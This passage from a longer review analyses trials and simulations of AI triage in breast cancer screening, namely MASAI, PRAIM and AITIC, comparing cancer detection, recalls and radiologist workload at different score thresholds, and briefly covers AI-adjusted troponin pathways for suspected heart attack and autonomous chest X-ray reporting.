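The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI group met the limit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as fewer missed cancers, which matches the counts, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Many Swedish regions have already begun introducing the method.

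Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference that needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity was calculated by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total number of screen-detected and interval cancers. Two randomized groups of this size should have had about the same number of cancers, yet the totals were 420 with AI and 355 without. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the following two years. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening round, and some might never have caused harm.

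The types of cancer found are mixed evidence for that last possibility. Each group had three low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless, so AI didn't add to those. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Results from the next screening round would help settle the question.

MASAI also can't show how much of the gain came from sorting. Radiologists saw the AI's score before reading each exam, and for scores of 8 and above they could turn on marks highlighting suspicious areas. The researchers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, expecting fewer false alarms on low-scoring exams and fewer misses on high-scoring ones. Radiologists might have found many of the same extra cancers with an AI that only marked suspicious areas.

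The increase in detection was 20% in the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the AI. Calculated from the counts, the increase among the last 26,000 women was over 50%, but that part of the trial had only about 150 cancers, so chance could also explain the difference.

### What automatic verdicts would have done in Sweden

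Lång and colleagues counted the cancers in each score band for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The software gave no score for 306 of them, and screening found no cancer in any of those women.

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8 to 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10, without the extra warning | 2,385 | 72 | 33 |
| 10, with the extra warning | 490 | 136 | 4 |

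If the AI had ruled out cancer in every woman with a score of 7 or lower, radiologists would have had 76% fewer examinations to read. Screening would have missed 6 of the 244 cancers, or 2.5%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 5%. Radiologists had to read about 5,000 of these low-score examinations to find each of those six cancers, which takes about 100 hours at the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. A screening program that keeps reading these examinations therefore treats a miss as at least 5,000 times as bad as a deferral, compared with 100 times in the earlier screening example.

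The count of six is probably too low, though. A single radiologist read these images and knew that the AI had rated them low risk, which was supposed to make a recall less likely. Two readers without that information might have found more.

Automation looks much worse at the upper edge. Radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 women with the extra warning, and 136 of the women they recalled had cancer. Automatic recall would have added the other 301, raising the number of healthy women recalled in the AI group from 617 to as many as 918, depending on how many of the 301 had a cancer that the radiologists had dismissed. Screening found no cancer in most of the women with scores in the top 1%.

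### PRAIM: normal tags and a safety net

PRAIM comes closer to a gray zone in the sense used here, because the AI marked both ends of the scale and left the middle unmarked. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports the study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The AI tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. For the most suspicious ones, it showed a "safety net" alert only if a radiologist had judged the images unsuspicious. Two radiologists read every examination, whatever the AI's result.

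The developers set the two thresholds on older German data so that 60% of examinations would be tagged normal and 1.5% would trigger the safety net. In use, the shares were 56.7% and 1.5%, which left about 42% between the two thresholds.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were nearly equal, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. But PRAIM wasn't randomized. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI's viewer, and some used it to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4, so the finding of no increase depends on the adjustment.

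The researchers weighted the examinations by the AI's tag and by which radiologists had read them. They also tested the method with a sham intervention and found almost no effect, as expected if the method works. This result is somewhat reassuring, but the check would have been unnecessary in a randomized trial.

At the lower edge, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations tagged normal, which was 1.6% of all the cancers in the study. They found 20 in 154,891 examinations in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group, a rate nearly twice as high. The difference is on the border of statistical significance, and the groups also differed in their sites and readers. Radiologists may have looked less carefully at images when they saw a normal tag, but they recalled slightly more of the tagged women in the AI group, which doesn't fit an explanation based on overtrust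 alone.

At the upper edge, 541 recalls after a safety-net prompt led to the 204 cancer diagnoses. The researchers say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Even if all 204 would have been missed, they would raise the number of cancers detected by about 14%, slightly less than the adjusted figure.

The study also includes a calculation in which nobody reads the examinations tagged normal. Detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would fall by 15%. Radiologists would read 57% fewer examinations, but their reading time would fall by less, because they already spend an average of only 39 seconds on those tagged normal, compared with 67 seconds on the others. By those averages, skipping the examinations tagged normal in the AI group would have saved about 46% of reading time.

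### AITIC: low scores without a reader, on paper

The Spanish trial tested automatic rule-out most directly. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how Elías-Cabot and colleagues applied two strategies to each of 31,301 women in Córdoba between 2022 and 2024. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI strategy, examinations that the AI scored from 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The trial used the same version of the AI as MASAI.

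The AI strategy ruled out 19,917 examinations and deferred 11,384, a deferral rate of 36%. It found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for double reading. Of the 24 cancers that only double reading found, 11 scored below the lower edge of the gray zone, and the AI-supported radiologists reading the deferred cases overlooked the other 13.

Nine of the 11 cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast from several X-ray angles. About 45% of the women had this type of imaging. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the workload reduction for each type of image, so readers can calculate the number of low scores for each.

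| Low-scoring examinations | Number | Share of examinations | Cancers radiologists found | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, mammograms | 30,464 | 76% | 6 | 0.2 |
| PRAIM, mammograms | 262,055 | 57% | 45 | 0.2 |
| AITIC, mammograms | about 10,800 | 62% | 2 | 0.2 |
| AITIC, tomosynthesis | about 9,100 | 66% | 9 | 1.0 |

The three mammography figures agree closely, although PRAIM used a different company's AI and the radiologists had different information about the scores. On tomosynthesis, the same edge let through about five times as many cancers. The numbers are small, but they suggest that programs should set the edges separately for each type of image.

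At the other end, recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, so about 190 more healthy women came back for tests. OncoDaily correctly reports that recalls exceeded the trial's limit, which was a relative increase of 5%, while the actual increase was 15%. Allegretto incorrectly reports that recalls met the limit.

In AITIC, two radiologists also read every woman's images in the usual way, so no woman depended on the AI alone. This made the trial safe to run, but it also means the trial has no group in which to count interval cancers after an automatic rule-out. Both strategies may have missed some cancers with low scores.

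### Other ways to use an upper edge

Several prospective studies added the AI to human readers without using low scores to skip human reading. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, a score above a preset threshold sent the examination to a consensus meeting even if the radiologists had seen nothing. According to the PRAIM article, the AI and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that adding the AI to both radiologists did better than ordinary double reading. Policies like these have a single threshold, and all examinations below it get the usual reading.

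Routine figures from Denmark look better still. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of women, and reading workload fell by a third. This was not a randomized comparison, so changes in the population, equipment or staff could have contributed.

Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, combined the studies published up to the end of 2025. In five non-randomized studies, detection was 22% higher with AI, with an interval from 8% to 37%. In three randomized or paired trials, it was 13% higher, but the interval ran from 17% lower to 55% higher. The policies differed so much that the average is a poor guide to any one of them, and the interval is wide partly because there were so few trials. Ciurescu and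 colleagues treat MASAI, the only randomized trial of the three, as the main evidence, which seems right.

### Simulated gains beside prospective ones

Simulations and prospective studies differ most clearly on recalls. In PRAIM's calculation, leaving the normal examinations unread would have lowered recalls by 15%. In AITIC, a strategy that left low-scoring examinations unread raised recalls by 15%.

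A simulation based on recorded reads is almost guaranteed to show fewer recalls, because it removes the recalls of low-scoring women and leaves every other decision unchanged. Researchers in Córdoba had earlier run a simulation of this type on 15,987 pairs of past examinations, described in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists*. In AITIC, by contrast, radiologists read the deferred cases anew. These cases included 21 known cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about 8 per 1,000 among all the women screened. The AI also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists, who recalled 15% of the women whose cases were deferred.

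Local rules probably added to this. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* explains that the Córdoba program recalls a woman if either reader wants to, without discussion. In MASAI, radiologists could take difficult cases to a consensus meeting, and most examinations had only one reader, which by itself leads to fewer false alarms.

The simulations underestimated cancer detection. In Leibig and colleagues' simulation, which used an earlier version of the AI in PRAIM, the AI and one radiologist together found about 3% more cancers than one radiologist alone. PRAIM reported 18% more cancers with the AI than two radiologists found without it. The simulation's historical data left out cancers that both readers had missed, whereas in live use a prompt from the AI can lead to a biopsy and a new diagnosis. PRAIM's figure may also be too high if the adjustment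 was imperfect.

Waiting long enough for missed cancers to appear solves part of this problem. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* simulated several lower edges of the gray zone on 114,229 past mammograms and included cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year of a normal reading. The simulation still can't show how radiologists would read the remaining cases.

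A simulation also cannot show whether scores will shift when the system is used on new cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, where it found 54% of cancers compared with 44% for the first reader. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without letting it affect care, and had to recalibrate the threshold because the distribution of scores had shifted. A hospital can run the same check at low cost before the edges of its gray zone affect any decisions.

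*Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a Swedish simulation using data from 547 women with cancer and 6,817 healthy women. No radiologist would have read the scans of women whose AI score fell below a lower threshold. Women above an upper threshold would have had further imaging, such as MRI, even if two radiologists had seen nothing. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) later tested the idea of extra MRI in a randomized trial, reported in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*.

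Several results from earlier sections have had no such follow-up and rest only on past reads. They include CoDoC's gains, the Safety-Aware ROC's comparison of two mammography systems, and the analyses of Swedish and Emory mammograms by Mastrianni and colleagues.

### Suspected heart attack

Emergency departments already use three zones to decide who can go home. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin, and clinicians following the European Society of Cardiology's fast pathway measure it on arrival and again an hour later. With one common test, they rule out a heart attack if the first level is below 5 nanograms per liter and the pain began more than three hours earlier, or if the first level is below 12 and changes by less than 3 within the hour. They rule one in if the first level is 52 or more or the change is at least 5. Everyone else stays for observation and more tests.

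Heart attack testing, unlike breast screening, has a large randomized trial in which people went home because their result fell below the lower edge of the gray zone. In the HiSTORIC trial, seven Scottish hospitals switched in random order to a pathway that ruled out a heart attack when the first troponin level was below 5. Among 31,492 patients, the share who went home without admission rose from 50% to 71%, and the average stay fell from 10.1 to 6.8 hours. Within 30 days of discharge, 0.4% of patients under the old pathway and 0.3% under the new one had a heart attack or died of heart disease. A doctor still examined every patient, so the decision to discharge didn't rest on the blood test alone.

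CoDE-ACS is a machine-learning model that keeps the three zones but adjusts their boundaries for each patient. It combines troponin with information such as age, sex and time since symptoms began into a score from 0 to 100. A score below 3 counts as a low probability of a heart attack, and a score of 61 or above as a high one. Doudesis, Lee and colleagues trained it on 10,038 patients and tested it on 10,286 others (*Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations*, 2023).

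| At arrival | Fixed troponin limits | CoDE-ACS |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability | 27% | 61% |
| Middle | 57% | 29% |
| High probability | 16% | 10% |

The NPV was similar and the PPV higher, so the middle zone shrank by half without an obvious loss of safety. But these patients already had a diagnosis and no doctor acted on the score, so the gain is simulated, like CoDoC's. HiSTORIC supports the idea of a lower edge, but it doesn't validate an edge calculated by a different method.

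### Chest X-rays

In 2021, the World Health Organization recommended that tuberculosis screening programs may use AI software instead of a human to read chest X-rays of people aged 15 or older. Each program chooses a single cut-off locally. People who score above it get a laboratory test without a clinician reading the X-ray first, and those who score below it usually aren't tested.

Routine programs can't easily measure how many cases they miss, because they test few people who score below the cut-off. They can estimate the number by testing a random sample of these people, or by giving everyone the molecular test for a while, as the centers in Dhaka did.

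Automatic rule-out is harder for hospital X-rays because so many are abnormal. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, applied a commercial system to past X-rays of 1,529 patients in the Copenhagen area, 1,100 of whom had abnormal X-rays. With the rule-out threshold set for very high sensitivity, the AI cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and 10 abnormal ones, one of which showed a critical finding. The deferral rate was therefore 91%, far higher than in breast screening.

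The AI's sensitivity was 99.1%, compared with 72% for the radiologists' own reports, but 10 of its 130 automatic verdicts (8%) were wrong. Many of the missed abnormalities may have been minor, and the radiologists overlooked far more. This study also used past images, so it can't show what happens to patients whose X-rays nobody reads.

### Nobody has randomized the width

None of the breast-screening studies compared one gray zone with another. MASAI compared one set of edges with no AI, PRAIM let radiologists choose whether to use AI, and AITIC applied a single set of edges to everyone. HiSTORIC came closest because it randomized when hospitals introduced the lower edge of a gray zone, but it changed the rest of the pathway at the same time and didn't involve AI.

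The required trial size is a large obstacle. Consider a trial comparing a single reading of mammograms scored 1 to 7, as in MASAI, with no reading at all. Based on the Swedish counts, leaving them unread would miss about 0.15 more cancers per 1,000 women. If all of these became interval cancers, the interval cancer rate would rise from 1.55 to 1.70 per 1,000, and the trial would need about 1.1 million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Comparing two nearby lower edges for the gray zone would take even more women.

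Detecting differences in workload and recalls takes far fewer women than detecting differences in missed cancers, so a trial could measure the first two by randomizing the width of the gray zone. For missed cancers, the practical method is to have people read every exam for a while, as in AITIC, and count the cancers that would have been missed with each candidate edge of the zone. Lång and colleagues also plan to store MASAI's mammograms so that they can run newer versions of the AI on them, which would allow the same count for other edges.
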